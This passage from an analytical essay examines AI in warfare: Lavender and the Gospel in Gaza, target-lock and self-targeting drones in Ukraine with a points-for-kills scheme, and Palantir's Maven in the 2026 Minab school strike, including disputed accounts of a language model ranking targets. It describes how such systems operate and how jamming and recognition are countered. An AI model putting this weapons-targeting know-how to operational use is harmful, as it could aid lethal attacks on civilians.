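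That depends on how a force uses the time the tools save. The British defence institute RUSI judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that Israel had used them more for speed than for accuracy. This is consistent with the officers' testimony that they stopped reviewing the intelligence behind junior targets after the sample check, and that the army no longer watched houses to count the people inside. Omand thought that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. He meant this as a caution against blaming AI, but it is largely compatible with Suchman's argument.

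### Who wanted more targets

The order of events suggests that people created the demand for machine-made target lists. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers investigated each one at length. After 7 October it decided to make every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, far more than analysts could investigate by hand. The army then made Lavender, which had been an auxiliary tool, its main source of names.

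In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) traces the demand to the top of the government and argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A summary of his article by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, includes an exchange from the second day of the war. The army chief, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that his forces had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. The broadcaster is openly hostile, calling the Israeli army genocidal in its headline, and its summary does not say who witnessed the exchange.

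If the exchange is accurate, Halevi's answer helps explain why leaders who wanted heavy bombing would need software to recommend targets. His officers needed approval for each target, which depended on some evidence linking the target to an armed group. Lavender and the Gospel could supply that evidence in bulk. On this reading, the programs met an existing demand, and leaders might have ordered heavy bombing without them.

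The programs did change what commanders could ask for. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so analysts could hardly have named tens of thousands of them within weeks. The programs also removed the pause that came when a force ran out of names. Another officer, C., said that if a strike fell through, he moved straight to the next target, because there were another 36,000.

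The habit of judging the work by its volume began before the war. In his 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 complained that people were a "bottleneck" who could not produce enough targets per day. During the war, one officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said the decision made sense to him at the time but seemed serious in retrospect. A fall in the number of attacks has no bearing on whether those 1,200 people were worth attacking, so his decision comes close to Winner's reverse adaptation.

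Senior commanders seem to have been less attached to the system. E. said they stopped bombing junior militants mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and other sources mentioned American pressure. Commanders could evidently set the long list aside when they had another use for the bombs, as American commanders did with Igloo White in 1972. The demand for targets probably came first from political leaders and commanders, and the tools then let it grow well beyond the number of names analysts could have supplied.

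### Who checked afterwards

In previous wars, Israeli intelligence checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this step for junior militants to save time. Officers learned from the air force that a building had collapsed, but often not whether the target had been inside. One described a strike at three in the morning on the home of a man who had been there at eight the previous evening. He had since moved to another house with his family, and two other families were in the building that was hit.

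A classified Israeli intelligence database that journalists obtained in 2025 listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May that year. That was 17 per cent of the roughly 53,000 deaths the health ministry had counted by then. The true share of fighters is probably higher, since intelligence could not name all of them. The figure also covers every kind of attack, so it cannot show how often Lavender was wrong.

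Courts and UN bodies have mostly examined the conduct of the war as a whole. UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, condemned the use of both programs in April 2024, according to the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). That November, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, mainly over the starvation of civilians but also over attacks on them. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. South Africa had already brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice.

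The Israeli military says it investigates exceptional incidents. According to TRT Haber's summary of Ben Daniel's article, by August 2026 it had examined about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had stood trial. The summary adds that the military recorded as terrorists all the people it killed after the algorithm had marked them. If so, it would have recorded a mistaken strike, such as one that killed a man because he was carrying his brother's old phone, as a success.

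## Drones in Ukraine: autonomy adopted because of jamming

Drone pilots in Ukraine often can't see the target in the last seconds of an attack because the enemy has jammed the drone's radio. Intelligence officers in Gaza, by contrast, could have spent longer checking the names a machine gave them. Because of the jamming, both the Ukrainian and Russian armies have adopted software that finishes an attack without the pilot. By 2026 both were also testing drones that pick their own targets, and some of the people responsible said the war had left them no choice.

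### Losing the link

A pilot flies an ordinary attack drone by radio while watching the video it sends back. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, and the drone usually crashes. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that jammers became standard around command bunkers and artillery positions, and on tanks and air-defence vehicles. Hills and the curve of the earth can also block the signals.

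Armies put jammers beside the things they most want to protect, so drone pilots tend to lose control on the final approach, when accurate steering matters most. Software that can steer the drone over this last stretch makes the jammers much less useful. Some drones instead keep the pilot in control to the end by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, although the cable adds weight and can snag.

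The software can do two different jobs. The first is what soldiers call target lock: a person finds a target on the video and marks it, and the drone follows that object even if the link fails. Near the occupied village of Borysivka, Russian jammers had twice stopped ordinary drones from reaching a suspected enemy drone team in some warehouses. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Lipa tried again with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture run by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa and his navigator checked the building against a map and agreed it was the target before he handed over control. The drone lost its connection on the way down but still hit the wall. It was unclear whether it hurt anyone inside.

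Only the second kind is an autonomous weapon. A person sends the drone to an area, and the software finds and attacks something that resembles the objects its makers trained it to recognise.

Searching also creates many more opportunities for error. Suppose the software mistakes one harmless object in a thousand for a military vehicle. A drone that passes 500 cars, sheds and tractors before it reaches a real target has about a 39 per cent chance of attacking one of them first. A drone on target lock can lose its target or drift onto something nearby, but it doesn't have to classify those 500 objects.

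### What each side was using by late 2026

Target lock had become routine in Ukraine. NORDA Dynamics, one of several Ukrainian suppliers, had delivered more than 50,000 of its add-on modules by the end of 2025. According to Trench Art, the technology spread first to small quadcopters in 2025 and then, in 2026, to winged drones that fly further. But at the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

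The best-known figure on effectiveness comes from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes her as writing that these systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* explains that her report drew on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Manufacturers have an interest in making their systems look effective, and the figure doesn't measure how often the drones hit the wrong target.

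The evidence on drones that choose their own targets is thinner, and most of it concerns Russia. In March 2025, Bondar told interviewers that nobody had deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine, as Nover reported in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. A year later, Bondar concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Ukrainian engineers had examined a model called the V2U and found a capable onboard computer but none of the equipment an operator would need to control the drone. In the field, V2Us appeared to select targets independently and coordinate in groups.

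A strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 drew more attention. Russian operators sent a Molniya, a cheap winged drone, towards a petrol station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear a block of flats, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

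Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators told the New York Times that the drone was choosing its own aim point, probably a propane tank. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. The investigators could also read the software, which showed what kinds of object its makers had trained it to attack. The software is the most important evidence because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna might be following a preprogrammed route.

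All these findings come from one side in the war. The American reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. That drone hit a wall on the way, so nobody can tell from the impact what it was aiming at. Bondar said the deaths would be the first documented case of their kind if the findings were confirmed, but her report three months earlier had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U.

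Even if the investigators are right, the software's choice explains little about these deaths. People decided to attack a city petrol station, normally a civilian object, and the software at most chose which part to hit. The drone then killed people because it flew into a building, so better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. According to Rzeczpospolita, local services say the Russian drones' targets included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites.

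Ukraine also has a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection, and it has flown in strikes on occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov. Fedorov promoted drone warfare for years and was defence minister for six months until President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in the summer of 2026. Kramer (2026) reports in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that the drone was not yet in mass production. The targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and Meduza found no reports of deaths.

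Fedorov also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Bondar's 2025 report, which found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that located, selected and attacked targets by itself. He may have meant target lock, which people also call "autonomous". El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that every system then deployed kept a person substantially involved, especially in choosing the target.

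### Why Ukrainian developers keep an operator

Ukrainians who work with these drones are often more cautious about them than the politicians who promote them. A captain who integrates new technology into the Khartia Brigade, Lipa's unit, told the New York Times that drones with AI tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons controlled by a skilled pilot. He compared full autonomy to the top of the Empire State Building and said his side was on the first floor. NORDA's software successfully chased a moving car in a demonstration, but this was in daylight, at low speed and with no other traffic.

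In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation. A tank looks much the same whether its crew is fighting or surrendering. Both armies also use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so recognising a vehicle's type does not establish which side it belongs to. The enemy can also change how things look. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off the software.

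Another specialist in the UNN article warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could lead a drone to attack friendly troops or civilians. He expects to need operators for years to come, but that does not guarantee that a person will pick the target. The operator he describes may only guide the drone to the right area, after which it searches for the target alone. The Russians apparently used this method in Zaporizhzhia.

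Most of these reasons are practical and will lose force as the software improves. The philosopher Peter Asaro, of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, objects to machines selecting targets at all, an objection that would apply even if recognition software were perfect. Some developers share part of his unease. Nazar Bigun, a founder of NORDA, said "I think we created the monster" and that he wasn't sure where it would go. He continues the work because of the war, and often visits the military cemetery in Lviv.

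### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine also shapes what its drone units attack by rewarding successful strikes, whether a person or software steers the drone. Units upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the army's battlefield software. Specialists at Brave1, a government technology programme, check the footage and award points, which units spend on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online shop. In May 2026, killing a Russian soldier earned 12 points and wounding one earned 8, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*. The Defence Ministry publishes a ranking of units.

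About 95 per cent of drone units had joined the scheme by April 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). Units ordered equipment worth $1 billion in the shop's first year. This equipment comes on top of ordinary military supply, so a unit with few points still receives weapons.

The ministry adjusts the reward points it offers as the war changes. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes four such adjustments.

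| Date | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Double points for hitting soldiers | Counter Russia's small infantry assault groups |
| March 2026 | Extra points for new methods | Find and spread tactics that work |
| April 2026 | A drone operator worth two infantrymen | Destroy Russian drone crews |
| December 2026 | Jet-powered attack drones worth five times the propeller type | Encourage units to intercept them |

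This is the main difference from Igloo White, where the Air Force kept its method of counting trucks after its own photographs gave it reason to doubt the method. Ukrainian commanders also have video of each hit they count. The ministry has added points for work that destroys nothing, such as reconnaissance and evacuating the wounded by robot.

Video has limits as evidence, though. Averre (2026) notes in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that a hit may not have destroyed anything. A convincing dummy could also earn points if the checkers thought it was real. Soldiers who hold a trench so firmly that nobody attacks it have little to film. A more serious problem is that killing a soldier earns four points more than wounding one, so the scheme will reward a war crime unless the checkers refuse points for killing soldiers already out of the fight.

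Fedorov's stated goal was to kill or seriously wound more than 50,000 Russian soldiers a month, a rate he believed would slow the invasion and then stop it. In April 2026 he said that raising the scheme's reward for hitting Russian soldiers had "paid off", and gave a figure of 35,300 for March, which was below his goal.

The ministry's annual totals are less clear. For 2025, hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026) gives about 820,000 hits, including 240,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded. For 2026 up to mid-November, Averre gives more than 2 million hits, including more than 320,000 soldiers. Monthly hits therefore rose from about 68,000 to about 190,000, but monthly casualties only from 20,000 to about 30,000. Soldiers fell from 29 to 16 per cent of hits, although the ministry had doubled the points for them.

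Units may have been shooting down more drones, which the scheme had begun to reward more widely, or Russian soldiers may have become harder to find. Many of the extra hits were probably worthwhile. But the total nearly tripled while the figure Fedorov cared about rose by half, so judging by the total would have overstated progress on his measure.

The casualty goal is also a count, and it rests on the theory that Russia can't replace its losses. So far Russia has replaced them with new contract soldiers, much as North Vietnam kept replacing its trucks. Territory is a better test because nobody earns points for it. Russia took 4,336 square kilometres in 2025 despite the 820,000 hits. In February 2026 Ukraine recovered about 200 square kilometres in five days, and CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* attributes much of this to the larger number of drones. That is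 evidence for the drone campaign as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the points contributed.

On balance, the scheme seems to serve the ministry's purposes, because officials keep changing the prices to suit aims they can state. Langdon Winner's reverse adaptation is more likely to appear inside a unit that wants to climb the ranking. Kramer reports in *Enter the killer robots* that the ministry offers foreign companies access to more than five million labelled battlefield videos for training AI, on condition that Ukraine receives the resulting models. This use of the footage could also encourage the ministry to value volume.

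### Did competition leave a choice?

Jacques Ellul argued that anyone who rejects a more efficient method loses to a rival who adopts it. Drones in Ukraine seem to fit his argument. Jamming stops ordinary drones, so when one side adds target lock, the other has to follow or waste most of its drones. Once both have it, the next advantage comes from drones that need no link at all and no pilot for each one. Both armies could end up using such drones even if neither wants to. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) already described an active race.

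Fedorov accepts most of this. In Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, he says that once somebody deploys the first fully autonomous robots, their spread will be practically inevitable. He concludes that Ukraine should deploy them first and regulate afterwards. The Ukrainian drone-software company The Fourth Law takes a similar view in an LB.ua interview, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development", 2026). Both may be right, but both also have a commercial interest. The Fourth Law makes a target-lock module, and since his dismissal Fedorov has founded a defence technology company whose main investor is Alex Karp, the head of the software firm Palantir.

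The argument is strong for target lock. A pilot who has chosen a target and then loses the picture gains nothing by letting the drone crash, and a commander who refused the software would need several times as many drones for the same result. The argument is weaker for drones that search for targets, because target lock and fibre-optic cables already deal with much of the jamming near a target. Searching lets an army strike beyond the reach of any link and use fewer operators. These advantages are real, especially for the smaller army, but a commander can weigh them against the risk of hitting the wrong thing.

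Events so far also fit the argument badly. Russia had used the V2U in combat since February 2025. If a rival's autonomous drone left no choice, Ukraine would have had to match it quickly or lose ground. Seventeen months later, Ukraine's own version was still not in mass production, yet Ukraine had started to regain territory with drones whose targets people mostly chose. The argument could still be right, because a small number of V2Us may not have been enough to matter, and the pressure to match them could grow.

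People in Kyiv also argued over these decisions, which suggests that the technology alone did not dictate them. Fedorov says he raised the share of the weapons procurement budget that went to drones and other new technology from 60 to 90 per cent. Generals called his ideas naive, and he says arms lobbyists worked for his removal. Zelensky dismissed him and then the general who had feuded with him.

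One can also argue that Ukraine does not serve its drones, even though it is under pressure to adopt them. Fedorov says Ukraine's main aim is to survive and keep its independence. Ukraine had that aim before it had these weapons, and the pressure comes from an invading army. By the test used for the river crossing and the warehouse, a drone that helps hold the front serves command, however quickly the army had to adopt it.

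This reply is right about the purpose, but that purpose doesn't justify every means. Survival is so broad an aim that people could defend almost any weapon as serving it, so somebody still has to show that a particular weapon helps. The reply also doesn't excuse Russia, which faces the same jamming but could end the pressure by ending its invasion. Jamming didn't require Russian operators to test a self-targeting drone on a petrol station beside a block of flats.

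Even under fire, both sides still had several choices. Commanders could decide where to send a searching drone, and Ukraine's tests against fuel stores and equipment in Crimea reportedly killed nobody. They could also limit the drone to certain kinds of target. Fedorov's aides said in the spring of 2026 that Ukraine's recognition software was mostly for identifying equipment rather than soldiers, which avoids the problem of the wounded man who can't let go of his rifle. Commanders could control a drone by cable where one would reach. Ukraine already films its strikes and pays specialists to check the hits, and the same people could count the strikes that hit the wrong target.

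## Maven and the strike on the Minab school, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The American target list described the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, although it had been a school for years. Planners prepared the strikes with the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir, and many people first asked whether an AI had picked the school. The evidence so far suggests that the cause was an old database error, which staff and software passed along without anyone checking it against the building.

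### From a detection to an approved target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Google took the contract but withdrew in 2018, after more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter. Palantir took over. Kevin Baker recounts in Artificial Bureaucracy that the company built a single interface for work that staff had done in eight or nine separate systems.

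Suppose the military uses Maven to target an Iranian missile launcher. A computer-vision model, which has learned to recognise objects in pictures, marks a shape in a satellite image as a probable launcher and gives a confidence score. Other software combines this with radar and drone data. An operator sees the mark on a map and can move it into the targeting process with three clicks ("left click, right click, left click", as a presenter says in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*). An entry for the launcher then appears on a board with a column for each stage of review, and moves across it from left to right. The software ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and an officer chooses among them. Depending on who is using it, Maven then either sends the strike plan to another officer for approval or moves it on to execution.

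People decide whether to pursue a detected target, how to attack it and whether to approve the attack. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). But the software influences each decision by determining what staff see first and which option is listed at the top.

Computer vision matters most for targets that are new or moving. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom) said computer vision had helped find targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, calls this the first such public statement about individual American strikes. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.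 In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Its models may well have improved since.

A correct detection can also lead to the deaths of the wrong people. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 night raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven correctly detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, but the detection could not show who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack. By Shabibi's account, the three men in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third, a father of five called Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim.

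Fixed sites such as the one in Minab usually enter the process from a list. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Centcom keeps this list, which the United States has built up over decades. Maven drew on records where analysts had put the Guards' compound years earlier, so no model had to detect it.

Palantir added language models to Maven in late 2024, years after the core system came into use. One was Claude, made by Anthropic, which was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon when the war began. Sources disagree about what Claude did. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Baker says it summarised documents and answered queries, and Defense One describes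 it as an interface that simplified the operator's work. Baker's and Defense One's accounts fit Maven's history better, since the system was finding targets and matching them to weapons before it had a language model. Even if Claude helped rank the targets, the school was on the list because of the older records, and the ranking could at most have affected whether the site was hit on the first day.

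### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing Maven in 2020, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. By the corps's comparison, 20 soldiers using Maven in the exercises handled as much targeting work as roughly 2,000 people did for the whole theatre during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

That goal leaves 3.6 seconds per decision. If a team of 20 shares the work, each person makes 50 decisions an hour and has 72 seconds for each, the same time the officer in the warehouse example had to approve a recommendation. At the same overall rate, a staff of 2,000 could have spent two person-hours on each decision.

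These figures show what the Army wanted from Maven, but they are a poor guide to what happened before the Iran war. The 1,000 decisions an hour were a goal, and no public record shows a headquarters working at that speed in combat. The comparison with 2003 is about volume, so it doesn't show whether the 20 soldiers caught as many bad targets as the 2,000 had. Much of the work saved was copying data between systems.

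### How the school stayed on the target list

*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of the strike. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. All of the officials were anonymous, and some may have wanted to blame another office or the software. But satellite images and other reporting support much of what they said about the site.

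The first failure was the database entry. In 2013 the building was still part of the Guards' compound. By 2016 a fence separated it from the compound, and an image from 2018 shows bright walls, a football pitch and play markings. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American commands with target data, nonetheless passed the building to Centcom with a code that labelled it a military target. The agency's main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

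In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the database that commands use for targeting. In a letter, Senator Kaine's office complains that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. CNN's sources said that analysts could not update all the entries before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

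The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff who assessed risks to civilians. The Biden administration set up a programme to reduce civilian harm after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the programme's teams helped compile no-strike lists, told planners how many civilians were likely to be near a target and suggested smaller weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of it. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Its staff fell by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The review was optional but had become routine, and Bloomberg's sources were not sure that it would have caught the error.

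The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, retelling Bloomberg's findings, adds that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so staff had to assess and approve those targets within days. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in past conflicts, but Maven condensed much of that work into minutes. The Guards' navy was high on Centcom's list, and the Minab site was recommended as a target for the first day.

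Some Centcom staff expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence behind a target was out of date or inconsistent. The officials did not know why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed that its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them.

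The Centcom staff trusted the absence of a warning, which differed somewhat from the automation bias of the Patriot crews, who trusted a classification on the screen. A Patriot operator could have compared the missile symbol with the speed data, but the Centcom staff had nothing on the screen to doubt. Anyone who believed that Maven had already checked for stale data also had less reason to check for it themselves.

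Staff had other chances to catch the mistake. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, and could have asked for a computer-vision program to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did, or whether Centcom vetted the target, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official said skipping that vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Confidence that the site was military reportedly remained high at every stage.

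Later counts of the dead are lower than early ones. Baker, writing in March, put the death toll at 175 to 180, and Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168. Airwars (2026), in an entry last updated in October, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Drop Site News reporters interviewed teachers, parents and firemen and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg puts the number of children killed at 123 or more.

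### What investigators found and who has answered

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school, but by June the military had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

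In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The investigators found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called for full compensation for the victims. The mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters.

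Unlike Bloomberg, the mission's investigators wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts may be true, since planners could have had an old entry for the compound and a new report that the commander was there. But if there was such a report, somebody had probably considered this site individually in the days before the strike, which makes the failure to look at a current picture harder to excuse.

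The mission found that American officers had aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, but did not claim that they knew they were bombing a school. It concluded that the United States acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). As with the Kargu-2, recklessness would probably not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the court.

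The finding also concerns the United States as a whole, and perhaps no single person knew enough to be convicted. The 2019 analyst knew that the building had changed but had no part in the strike. The commander who approved the strike may have known only that the file listed it as a naval facility. To convict the commander of recklessness, prosecutors would need evidence of broader awareness, for example that the commander knew many entries were ten years old and approved them anyway. The Pentagon's report might contain such evidence.

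The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. The White House and the State Department rejected it, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. The official may well be right about the planners' intentions, but the mission's complaint was about verification.

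Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the full investigation in March and promised Congress in May that he would be transparent. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing.

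Karen Gibson, a retired general and Centcom's former director of intelligence, said in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible". The latest detailed reports on the inquiry, from October 2026, name no commander, analyst or official who lost a post or faced charges. By then, Washington had announced no compensation for the families.

### Baker on speed and judgement

Baker's explanation starts with how offices work. No written procedure fits every case, so an organisation needs people who notice when a rule or category has stopped fitting. But an organisation that draws its authority from following rules can't easily admit that its results depend on somebody's discretion. Its staff therefore exercise judgement in meetings, second reviews and awkward questions to colleagues, while appearing only to follow procedure. Baker calls this the "bureaucratic double bind".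 Anyone who measures the process by its speed will see these activities as waste and remove them, and the organisation will have no official reason to object, because it never acknowledged what they were for.

Baker thinks this is what happened when Palantir turned the stages of targeting into columns on a screen. The rules of engagement are still there, but staff have fewer occasions to notice that a case doesn't fit them. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has praised bee swarms for passing on information without weekly reports or meetings. Baker replies that the meetings gave people a chance to raise doubts.

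Baker's best evidence is a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some shifts in the American-run air operations centre, where they worked under stricter rules of engagement and took longer to reconsider risks before approving a strike. Fyfe found no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage on their shifts. This is suggestive, but serious errors are rare enough that some shifts will have none by luck, and the stricter rules may have mattered more than the slower pace. Baker also cites Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's high-value targeting in the same war and recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed the intended person. Baker blames the fast targeting cycle, though leaders who hide and move around are hard to find even when targeting is slower.

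In the weeks after the strike, members of Congress and journalists asked whether Claude had selected the school and whether such models were reliable enough for war. Baker also objects that these questions drew attention away from the officials who chose to start the war and to treat deliberation as delay, and from those who chose to build a system for making a thousand decisions an hour. If the public calls the strike an AI error, he argues, it will look for a better algorithm and those people will not have to explain themselves.

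Albergotti's sources also blame humans, but they mean the analysts who compiled the target list and missed the changes in the pictures. A search of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school, and Albergotti suggests that an AI would probably not have made this mistake. The analysts may have been at fault, but they had little say over the schedule, the staffing or the old database. This account also clears the software too quickly. The inquiry's officials listed over-reliance on Maven among the causes, and somebody decided to make Maven central to the process without ensuring that it, or anyone else, would check the age of the data.

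### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Baker's precedent for Minab is the bombing of the Chinese embassy during NATO's air war over Kosovo. He takes it from *Information Technology and Military Power* by Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who served there as a US Navy intelligence officer. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA nominated only one during the war, the headquarters of a Yugoslav supply agency. CIA analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the position from three outdated maps. They picked a building 440 metres from the right one, and the Chinese embassy had recently moved into it. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists.

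The State Department knew about the embassy's move, but the military's database of facilities had not been updated to show it. The target passed several reviews because each relied on the one before. Lindsay calls this circular reporting. The growing number of supporting documents looked like independent confirmation, but they all repeated the same error. Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003, when several radars showed the same nonexistent missile.

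On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst called headquarters with doubts. Someone asked specifically about collateral damage, and the analyst could not express the concern in those terms. The procedure allowed for an estimate of civilian harm but apparently gave the analyst no way to raise a feeling that it was the wrong building.

Belgrade closely resembles Minab. In both cases one part of the American government had the right information, the targeting database did not, and repeated reviews made a bad entry look well tested. But Belgrade also weakens Baker's argument about speed. NATO did not have Maven in 1999. It had many staff, many meetings and even an analyst who correctly suspected a mistake, but this informal judgement did not prevent the bombing of the embassy. Baker can answer that Clark's demand for 2,000 targets created the same pressure for volume, and he does say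 that the problem is older than computers. But that would mean the demand caused the harm, and a faster tool only made a larger demand possible.

### Whether more time would have saved the school

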